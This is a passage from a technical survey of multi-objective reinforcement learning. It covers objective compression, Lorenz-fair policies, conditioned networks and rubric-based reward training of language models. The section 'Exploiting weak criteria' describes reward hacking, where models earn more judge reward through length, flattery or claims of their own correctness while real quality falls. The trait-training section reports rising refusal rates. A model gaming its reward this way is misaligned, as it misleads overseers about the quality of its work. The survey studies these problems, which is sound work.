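People can also choose the groups themselves. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) simulates a similar junction with eight lanes and uses four objectives, the waiting times of traffic from the north, east, south and west. A city official can understand these objectives and argue about their weights. However, they may not be the most efficient groups, because cars from the same direction can face different lights. The signal has one phase for left turns from the north and south and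 another for the remaining north–south traffic. A learned compression might find groups that match the phases better, but its four averages would be harder to explain. Giuliani and colleagues concede that their components do not make the solutions directly understandable.

### A rare safety signal

The reconstruction error is influenced most by rewards that vary a lot. Safety rewards often vary very little because accidents are rare, so they would often have little influence on the error. This is an inference from the error formula, not an experimental result.

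Suppose the junction has a seventeenth reward, which is −1 when a car nearly hits a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. If this happens once in 1,000 steps, g can always predict the average and have a mean squared error of only about 0.001. If each waiting-time reward has a variance of 1, explaining one more percent of the variance in a single lane's reward reduces the error by 0.01, ten times as much as reconstructing the safety reward perfectly would.

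Training could therefore leave the safety reward with a tiny coefficient in every row. Suppose the largest is 0.001. Since every reachable weighting is a mixture of the rows, no user can give safety a weight above 0.001. The average lane has a weight of about 0.06, so reducing the waiting in one lane by one unit would offset about 60 near misses. The resulting policy could still be undominated, as the theorem guarantees, because preventing those near misses would make some cars wait longer.

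Learning A during training could make this worse. As the agent becomes safer, near misses disappear from its recent experience, so failing to preserve them adds even less to the reconstruction error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues describe a similar danger for reward functions learned from data in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Such a function can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because optimising the policy changes the situations it encounters. They did not study compression, but a low reconstruction error protects no better against such a change.

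An engineer could multiply the safety reward by 100, which would raise its variance 10,000-fold, so the compression would be likely to preserve it. A simpler solution is to leave safety out of the compression and give the agent five rewards, four for traffic and one for safety. A policy that is undominated on those five is also undominated on the original seventeen, because every original objective has a positive coefficient in at least one of the five rewards. The user could then give safety any weight, though with a weight of 1 the agent could stop all traffic without penalty. Park and Sung leave a version of their method with safety constraints to future work.

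## Keeping only policies that treat the objectives evenly

Compression shrinks a ten-objective problem by merging objectives. Another way to shrink it is to keep all ten but discard policies that serve some objectives well at the expense of others. This makes most sense when each objective measures the benefit to a different group of people.

### Comparing running totals

Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare distributions of income, is one such rule. Sort a policy's returns from lowest to highest, so that s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_d, and take running totals:

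L(v) = (s₁, s₁ + s₂, …, s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)

A policy's Lorenz vector lists the running totals of its returns, added in order from the worst-off objective to the best-off. The first entry is the return on the worst-off objective, the second is the combined return on the two worst-off, and the last is the total over all objectives. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

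| Returns | Sorted | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| (5, 3) | (3, 5) | (3, 8) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 7) |

A policy with values (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates one with (8, 0), because its lowest value is higher (3 versus 0) and the totals are equal. Pareto dominance would keep both. Neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) Lorenz-dominates the other, since (3, 4) has the higher lowest value but (8, 0) has the higher total.

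The rule rests on the Pigou–Dalton principle from economics, which says that moving some reward from a better-off objective to a worse-off one is an improvement if the amount is no larger than the gap between them. Moving 3 points turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that whenever one vector Lorenz-dominates another, some series of such transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the worse vector to the better one. For example, a transfer turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and a Pareto improvement turns that into (11, 11).

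Filtering by Lorenz dominance can still keep a very uneven policy. Suppose one policy gives 71 points to one group and nothing to the other nine, while another gives all ten groups 7 points each. The even policy doesn't dominate the uneven one, because its total is 70 points rather than 71.

A user can settle such cases with the generalised Gini welfare function, a weighted sum of the sorted returns:

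G(v) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_d > 0

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (3, 4) scores 3.2 and (8, 0) scores 1.6. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, (8, 0) scores higher, at 3.6 to 3.45. As *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* points out, this function is also a weighted sum of the running totals. A policy that Lorenz-dominates another therefore scores higher under every such set of weights, so the user can discard the dominated policy without choosing weights.

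Keeping only Lorenz-optimal policies can remove a great many policies. In Perny and colleagues' chain of decisions, where every outcome is on the Pareto front, only the two most even splits are Lorenz-optimal. But they also give a modified chain in which each extra point for the worse-off objective takes two points from the other. Every step towards equality then lowers the total, and the number of Lorenz-optimal outcomes again grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

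With three objectives, returns of up to 10,000 and a tolerance of 10%, their approximation grid has at most 941,192 cells for the Pareto front and 186,935 for the Lorenz front. With ten objectives, the same formulas give limits of nearly 10²⁰ and about 10¹⁴, so the Lorenz front saves far more cells, but its grid is still far too big to search.

### A parameter for relaxing the rule

Michailidis and colleagues add a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that makes the rule less strict. Write σ(v) for the sorted returns. Then v λ-dominates v′ if

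λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v) Pareto-dominates λσ(v′) + (1 − λ)L(v′)

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted returns directly.

For two policies with values (5, 4) and (8, 0), the first entries in the comparison are 4 and 0 for every λ, and the second entries are 9 − 4λ and 8. The balanced policy, (5, 4), therefore dominates when λ is at most 0.25, and both policies are kept when λ is higher.

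Michailidis and colleagues prove that the resulting sets are nested. If λ₁ ≤ λ₂, then

Lorenz front ⊆ λ₁ front ⊆ λ₂ front ⊆ Pareto front

Raising λ can only add options, and every option is still Pareto-optimal.

Even at λ = 1, the rule is stricter than Pareto dominance. It discards (1, 3) in favour of (4, 2) because the sorted vector (2, 4) beats (1, 3), although each policy is better on one objective. The rule also changes abruptly near λ = 0. At λ = 0, (5, 3) dominates (8, 0), but at any λ above 0 it does not, because the second entry compared is 8 − 3λ for (5, 3) and 8 for (8, 0). A transfer that lowers the highest return then counts as an improvement only if the total also rises.

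Michailidis and colleagues illustrate the choice with two transport lines that start from the same place and serve three groups. The line for λ = 0 has returns of 52, 61 and 47 (in units of 0.0001), and the line for λ = 1 has returns of 33, 63 and 50. By the formula above, the second line is kept only if λ is above 0.875. It gives two groups slightly more but the other group much less, and its total is lower, so many planners would be happy to discard it.

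### Learning to reach a requested return

Lorenz dominance determines which policies to keep, but an agent still has to find them. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) introduced a method that needs no weights on the objectives. A Pareto conditioned network (PCN) takes as input the current state, the return vector the user wants and the number of steps in which to earn it, and outputs a probability for each action.

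The network learns by imitating the agent's earlier runs. Suppose that in one run the agent turned left with seven steps remaining and went on to earn a return of (5, 3). The network is then trained to turn left in that state when seven steps remain and the requested return is (5, 3). Even a run with a poor return is a valid example, because it correctly shows how to get that return.

To improve, the program picks an undominated return from its stored runs and raises one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated runs. It then gives the network this slightly better return as a target. During the run, it subtracts each reward from the target, so the network's target is always the return that remains to be earned. If the new run is good, the program stores it and trains the network on it.

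The store is small, so the program can keep only some runs. It measures how far each run's return is from the nearest undominated return and discards the most distant runs first. It also penalizes runs whose returns are crowded together, which keeps some variety.

PCN can find policies that no weighted sum picks. It found all ten points on the front of Deep Sea Treasure, where Shah and Jeewa's weighted sums found two. Reymond and colleagues also tested it on Walkroom, a grid with two to nine dimensions. Each dimension is an objective, and each step along a dimension subtracts one point from its objective. PCN did better than MONES, an evolutionary method, when there were more than four objectives. Another baseline, which trained a separate policy for each trade-off, required too much computation with more than five objectives.

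Lorenz conditioned networks (LCN), from Michailidis and colleagues, have the same inputs and learn by the same kind of imitation. The difference is in the store, where LCN measures each run's distance from the nearest return that no other Lorenz-dominates. That still leaves (8, 0) as a target alongside (3, 4), so the researchers also tried two versions that measure every run's distance from a single reference point:

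- LCN-Redist takes the stored run with the highest total and divides that total equally among the objectives.
- LCN-Mean takes the average of all the returns that are not Lorenz-dominated.

If the store contains (8, 0) and (3, 4), the reference point for LCN-Redist is (4, 4). Before any rescaling, (3, 4) is 1 unit from that point and (8, 0) is about 5.7 units from it, so the uneven run, (8, 0), is removed first.

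### Transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues compared these methods with PCN and GPI-LS on their transport-line task, using two to ten house-price groups. The Xi'an map has 841 cells, and each line takes 20 steps. Its travel demand comes from the movements of 25 million mobile phones over a month. The Amsterdam map has 1,645 smaller cells, and each line takes 10 steps. Its demand is estimated from a general law of human mobility. Each method trained for at most 30,000 steps, which is 1,500 complete lines in Xi'an and 3,000 in Amsterdam. The results are averages over five random seeds.

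The table shows normalised scores for Xi'an.

| Groups | Hypervolume, PCN | Hypervolume, LCN | Expected utility, PCN | Expected utility, LCN | Expected utility, LCN-Redist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
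| 9 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

PCN's hypervolume drops sharply at seven groups and is close to zero from eight onward, while LCN still scores 0.46 with ten. This is probably because almost every run is on the Pareto front, as the counts of undominated vectors suggest. The sizes of the final sets are consistent with this, since PCN had fewer than ten undominated policies with up to three groups and more than sixty with ten, while LCN stayed below ten throughout.

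LCN looks weaker when measured by expected utility. Its score falls from 0.95 to 0.38, not far above PCN's 0.27. Only LCN-Redist does well with ten groups, but it loses the advantage of a small set because it keeps nearly as many policies as PCN once there are more than six groups. Its policies are also nearly as unequal as PCN's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.46, on a scale that runs from 0, where every group gets the same, towards 1, where one group gets everything.

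The researchers' third measure, Sen welfare, combines the total with this coefficient:

Sen welfare = total return × (1 − Gini coefficient)

Sen welfare gives (5, 3) a value of 7, (3, 4) a value of 6.5 and (8, 0) a value of 4. With ten groups in Xi'an, the normalised scores were 0.81 for LCN, 0.80 for LCN-Mean, 0.56 for LCN-Redist and 0.43 for PCN. LCN should score highest on this measure because Sen welfare is equivalent to a Gini-weighted sum, which always favours a Lorenz-dominant policy. With ten groups, it weights the worst-off group 19 times as heavily as the best-off. The hypervolume result is better evidence for LCN because hypervolume doesn't reward equality directly.

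That evidence comes from Xi'an alone. In Amsterdam, every method tested with five or more groups had a hypervolume of 0.00. One probable reason is that a ten-step line can't serve every price band. If the reference point is zero, a line that misses one group adds no hypervolume, however well it serves the others. The methods still differed on the other measures. With ten groups, LCN-Redist again had the best expected utility, at 0.92 compared with 0.50 for LCN and 0.32 for PCN. LCN-Mean had the best Sen welfare, at 0.82 compared with 0.22 for PCN.

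So no version was best at everything. Michailidis and colleagues recommend LCN-Redist to planners who want many options and LCN-Mean to those who have many groups and put strict fairness first.

### A short training budget and a predictable city

GPI-LS did badly in Xi'an. The researchers stopped testing it beyond six groups there and five in Amsterdam because its running time was rising quickly. The long running time is a drawback, but the low scores are weak evidence of how GPI-LS copes with many objectives. Its expected utility in Xi'an was already 0.27 with only two groups, compared with 0.96 for PCN. Michailidis and colleagues partly blame the limit of 30,000 steps, since the original experiments with GPI-LS on larger problems ran for more than 200,000. In Amsterdam with four groups, GPI-LS had the highest expected utility of all the methods, at 0.92.

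The simulated cities also suit imitation because nothing in them is random: each line starts from the same cell, and each move always has the same result. When outcomes are partly random, copying successful runs can teach a network to choose worse actions. Suppose one action earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 6. Every past run that earned 10 took the gamble, so a network asked for 10 will gamble too and average 5.

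Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, show that methods of this family need not converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. Their result leaves out errors from neural networks and limited data, so undertraining does not explain the failure. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) likewise treats the problem as one that scale and data alone cannot fix, and proposes a method that also learns a model of the environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to requesting one kind of success and later measuring another, as in the example, where the request is for one lucky run but the score is an average.

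In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) tested PCN in a more random setting, an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. PCN and GPI-LS did worst on fairness. But PCN's hypervolume was about 4% below the best, or less than 1% per objective, so the sharp drop at seven groups in Xi'an does not occur in every problem with seven objectives.

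Siddique and colleagues' methods add the generalised Gini function to the envelope method. The network still takes weights as an input, but the weights apply to the sorted returns. Two of the three versions also track the rewards already earned, so that the agent can favour an objective that has fallen behind. They think that training on specific return targets limits LCN's ability to handle new preferences, but they did not include LCN among their baselines.

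They also argue that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. This is true only if the agent may mix policies at random. Suppose the fixed policies are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and Gini welfare puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher. Then (4, 4) has the highest Gini welfare of the three, but it is outside the convex coverage set. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two policies gives an average return of (5, 5), which has higher Gini welfare than (4, 4).

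*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fairness should apply to expected returns, a standard that would favour deciding by coin toss. But a city builds a metro line only once, so the group that loses the toss gets no line.

### Objectives that cannot trade places

Lorenz dominance sorts each policy's returns before comparing policies, so it ignores which objective received which return. Ten different returns can be assigned to ten objectives in more than 3.6 million ways, and Lorenz dominance treats all of them as equally good. This is why it is impartial between groups of people and can discard so many policies.

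Even when the objectives represent groups of people, treating them impartially is a value judgment. The rule gives the same rank to a transport line that gives the richest neighbourhoods 8 points and the poorest 2 as to one that does the opposite, so it can't prioritise poor areas. The transport rewards are also percentages of each group's demand, which treats groups equally but not individual travellers, because serving 1% of a group that makes 1,000 trips counts as much as serving 1% of a group that makes 100,000.

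For safety and speed, the assumption fails altogether. Suppose a robot can use either of two policies:

| | Safety | Speed | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 9 | 2 | (2, 9) |
| Fast policy | 3 | 10 | (3, 10) |

The fast policy dominates at every value of λ, because 3 is greater than 2 and 10 is greater than 9. Pareto dominance would keep both policies, but the program would discard the careful one even though it is three times as safe by this measure, so a user who cares mainly about safety would never see it.

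The result also depends on units. If the engineer measures speed in units one tenth as large, the returns become (9, 20) and (3, 100), and neither policy dominates. Rescaling an objective doesn't affect Pareto dominance, but it can affect Lorenz dominance, which adds the objectives together and so requires a common scale. Engineers can put safety and speed on a scale from 0 to 1, but doing so means judging how much speed a given amount of safety is worth.

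Negative rewards can also limit which version of LCN is usable. On Deep Sea Treasure, Michailidis and colleagues could use only the plain version, without reference points, because the reward for fuel use is negative. Safety rewards are often negative too, such as −1 for each collision.

An engineer could still apply Lorenz dominance to part of a problem. At a junction with sixteen lanes, the waiting times share a unit, and drivers in different lanes may deserve equal treatment. The program could compare the lanes by their running totals and compare safety separately, keeping a policy unless another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. This would keep the safest options and remove policies that leave one lane waiting for no good reason.

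## Language models trained on many criteria at once

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next word or part of a word, and its reward usually comes only when the answer is finished. A good answer to a medical question has to be accurate, complete, clear and safe, so developers have begun to train these models on several rewards at once.

Some developers add up the outputs of different scoring systems. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward for the 2025 model Kimi k1.5 combined automatic checks of the answer, a length score and a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human judgments. Other developers use a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, and have a second language model, the judge, check which ones each answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*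 (2026), a survey of rubrics, explains that rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for tasks where no program can check the answer.

### A rubric for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used language models to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric was meant to have 7 to 20 criteria, but the average was 7.5. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation.

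One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The table summarises its rubric, with the weights the researchers gave each type of criterion in training.

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula for the full amount | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (a unit of dose) | Essential | 1.0 |
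| Explains why the first dose should be only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets one of the test results | Optional | 0.3 |
| Handles the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

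r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not

An answer that recommends an incorrect 400 mEq but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the correct 150 mEq but leaves out the calculation, the patient's details and the optional point scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. Training therefore favours the answer with the wrong dose.

It is hard to say how many objectives such a model has. Each question has about seven or eight criteria, but the medical set contains about 155,000 altogether, and the third criterion for one question is unrelated to the third for another. Unless someone sorts the criteria into shared categories, there is no fixed list of ten objectives to weight and no Pareto front to map. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria in a similar way, by the ability they test, and uses the groups to train weaker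 abilities. On science questions, this training raised scores by up to 7.43 points over the starting model.

### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One version used the weighted sum. In another, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which leaves the choice of utility function to the judge. The single mark worked better than the weighted sum. Compared with marks from a judge that had no rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by 7%, both in relative terms.

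GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning what that judge rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because its questions have fixed correct answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
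| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points, while a rubric written using the reference answer added 12. Breaking an answer into criteria therefore helps, but much of the improvement comes from having a good reference answer.

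Labeling criteria by importance made surprisingly little difference. Models trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, while removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfall criteria because it is hard to predict which mistakes will matter.

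*Autorubric* reports a smaller gain. Training raised the average rubric score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same 81 prompts that the researchers used to choose which saved version of the model to keep. Only 30 of the 81 answers met every criterion after training, up from 21.

### Ten criteria, eleven totals

Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The algorithm then compares each answer's total reward r with the rest of the group:

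A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

A plays the same role as the advantage in PPO.

Ten yes/no criteria can produce 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of passes and failures. If the criteria are weighted equally and added up, the total has only 11 possible values, from 0 to 10. There are 252 ways to score 5 and ten ways to score 9. An answer that fails only on safety scores 9 and gets the same training signal as one that fails only on tone.

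Whether this is a problem depends on the utility function. For someone who values only the number of criteria met, the two answers are equally good and should get the same signal. Someone who cares more about safety can distinguish them by giving safety a larger weight, without changing the algorithm.

Dividing by the standard deviation can lose information even when the sum is the right utility function. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes/no rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, although in the second case the better answer meets both criteria instead of one.

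Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from exam design. It estimates an answer's overall quality from which criteria the answer passes, and gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from weak ones. However, it assumes that better answers are more likely to pass each criterion. Criteria for thoroughness and brevity would break this assumption, because an answer that does better on one often does worse on the other.

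### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues' own method, compares the answers on each reward before adding anything up:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group average of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_dA_d

A final normalisation across the whole training batch stops A from growing as the developer adds rewards. Before this step, totals of 0 and 2 in the two-answer example now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1.

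With ten criteria, this method gives extra influence to rare passes and rare failures. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers pass on safety and 8 pass on tone. With equal weights, failing lowers an answer's advantage by 4.0 points on safety and 1.9 on tone, compared with passing, so the answer that fails only on safety now ranks below one that fails only on tone. The safety penalty is larger because safety failures are rarer, not because they are more important. If 8 answers passed on safety and 15 on tone, the penalties would swap. A criterion that all 16 answers pass, or all 16 fail, has no effect.

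Normalising each reward separately also doesn't resolve a complete conflict between two rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. Each score on the second reward is 1 minus the score on the first, so with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel. All three advantages are then zero under GDPO, as they are under GRPO, although Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would make them non-zero.

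Unlike GCR-PPO, GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation. It applies the weights afterwards, so the division doesn't erase them. But each reward's influence still changes during training as its pass rate changes, so a weight of 2 on safety doesn't mean that a unit of safety is always worth two units of something else.

Several other groups found similar problems with adding rewards before normalising them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) showed that GRPO could optimise one objective at the expense of the others, and proposed reweighting the rewards according to their variance. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that when the algorithm combined two rewards before normalising, one had about ten times as much influence on the gradient as the other, and accuracy suffered. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes how a reward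 for correct formatting can reach its maximum early in training and dilute the reward for accuracy.

### Results with two to five rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. The first had one reward for calling software tools correctly and another for using the right format. Over five training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

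The second task rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping their answers under 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct with GRPO | Correct with GDPO | Too long before training | Too long with GRPO | Too long with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
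| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and answer length, but training made all three models' answers somewhat less accurate as they became much shorter. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1, so its advantage is clearer for length than for accuracy.

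The third task had three rewards: passing code tests, keeping answers short, and avoiding crashes or other errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

*What to Edit Next* (2026), on a system that suggests image edits, normalises five rewards separately, including length and variety, though this is still fewer than ten. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also adjusts for how well the model has already mastered each reward, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) deals with rewards that rise together or trade off. These correlations matter more as the number of rewards grows. If five of ten criteria are near-duplicates, normalising them separately still counts their shared goal five times.

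The weights gave only crude control. Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving hard problems, so the model learned it first almost regardless of the weights.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers was more effective. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect after this change. A developer could similarly make a speed reward depend on passing a safety check.

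### Models with adjustable weights

A developer who wants one language model to serve many preferences can write the objectives' weights into the prompt. This is the same approach as the weight-conditioned network described earlier, so training on random weightings covers the possible weightings of ten objectives just as sparsely. *One Model for All*, the steering method mentioned earlier, tested scaling on the fruit tree task, which has six objectives.

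Another approach, "rewarded soups", dates from 2023. Ramé and colleagues trained copies of a model on different rewards and then averaged their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_dθ_d

Here θₖ is the full set of parameters of the copy trained on reward k. Ten rewards require ten trained copies, but after that, changing the reward weights only requires averaging the parameters again. However, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging behaviour. If one copy has learned to answer briefly and another to explain everything, the averaged model may do neither well.

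Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, suggest that parameter averaging might work for correlated objectives but not for competing ones. In earlier work, they combined the models' internal signals instead, which did better than averaging parameters but worse than training a policy directly for each trade-off. They note that systematic comparisons of such methods on language models are "particularly lacking".

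### Fifteen traits at OpenAI

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained an OpenAI model on fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A language model generated conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one trait under pressure or uncertainty and came with criteria for that trait. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and a baseline model got the same amount of training on standard data alone.

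The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and other topics. Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. On new conversations like those in training, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and all seven traits they tested improved.

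The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten benchmarks they compared, so the gains seem to come from the reward criteria and not just the conversations.

The experiment measures whether the traits improve together, but not whether they conflict. Each conversation has criteria for only one trait, so training never scores one answer on all fifteen. The paper does not vary the weights or test whether training on one trait makes another worse. The seven tested traits mostly concern honesty, caution and fairness. The eight untested traits include "dense usefulness" (fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer) and "bounded initiative" (moving an unclear task forward). These two seem more likely to conflict with caution.

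Refusal rates give some indirect evidence of a trade-off. With trait training, they rose from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday requests, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment benchmarks, and from 7% to 40% on a test about emotional reliance on the model. However, when both models answered, the trait-trained one still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its score on a software engineering benchmark also rose, from 0.234 to 0.305, so the extra refusals didn't come with a measured loss of ability.

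Together with the rubric studies, this is good evidence that a language model can learn from many rewards, including sums of roughly seven to ten criteria. None of the studies tests a model across the full range of trade-offs among ten objectives. They also don't show that a model can choose the right trade-off itself, because people or other models wrote the criteria and either set the weights or left the weighting to a judge.

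### Exploiting weak criteria

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias may favour answers that are long, flatter the user or vouch for their own correctness. A model can then earn more reward by writing such answers, even if their quality does not improve.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training score with a measure of quality that uses neither the training judge nor its rubrics. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the training score kept rising. On the HealthBench-Hard benchmark, the gap between the two grew from 29% to as much as 44%. On the ResearchQA benchmark, quality fell 22 points from its peak. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount would not produce this pattern, because quality would keep rising with the score.

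The paper's remedy is to score all the answers to a prompt on the same random selection of criteria and change the selection at every step. This makes it harder for the model to rely on a fixed template. With equal weights, though, the average score over all selections of a given size equals the score on the full rubric, so a criterion that the judge marks as met too easily still raises the model's score on average. A random selection can also leave out the only safety criterion.

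*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors by the training judge from flaws in the rubric. It has a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regrade the same answers and uses their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Since the panel and the training judge use the same rubric, any difference in scores comes from the judge. The test can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

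Developers sometimes combine several reward models to prevent reward hacking, and *RubricArmor* (2026) lists this as a common defence. It works best when all the models score the same quality but make different mistakes. Ten reward models for ten different goals don't offer this protection. If the safety model is easy to fool, the other nine scores won't show the error because they measure other qualities, and the false safety score is added to the total.

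*RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins, which may be especially useful for safety. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of rubrics for training safer agents, used 200 training examples to compare rubrics written by three leading models with a version revised by people. The scores were broadly consistent, but the human version was generally stricter, mainly because people corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague.

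The wording of a criterion can reverse what it rewards. The pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Gunjal and colleagues intended pitfall criteria to describe good behaviour, so meeting one earns a positive weight of 0.9. A judge that took this criterion literally would reward the model for leaving out the warning.

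## Giving safety priority: limits, rankings and risk-averse scoring

In a weighted sum, enough extra speed can always make up for a collision. Engineers who don't want that can set a limit on collisions, rank safety above speed, or use a score that weights losses more heavily than gains. These methods can lead them to choose different policies from the same list.

Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, none of which dominates another:

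| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 5 |
| Medium | 24 | 1 |
| Slow | 15 | 0.9 |

To use a weighted sum, the engineer has to set a penalty for each collision, measured in deliveries. Over 1,000 hours, the fast policy makes 6,000 more deliveries than the medium one and has four more collisions, a gain of 1,500 deliveries per extra collision. The medium policy makes 9,000 more deliveries than the slow one and has 0.1 more collisions, a gain of 90,000 deliveries per extra collision. So the fast policy scores highest if the penalty is below 1,500 deliveries, the medium one if it is between 1,500 and 90,000, and the slow one if it is above 90,000.

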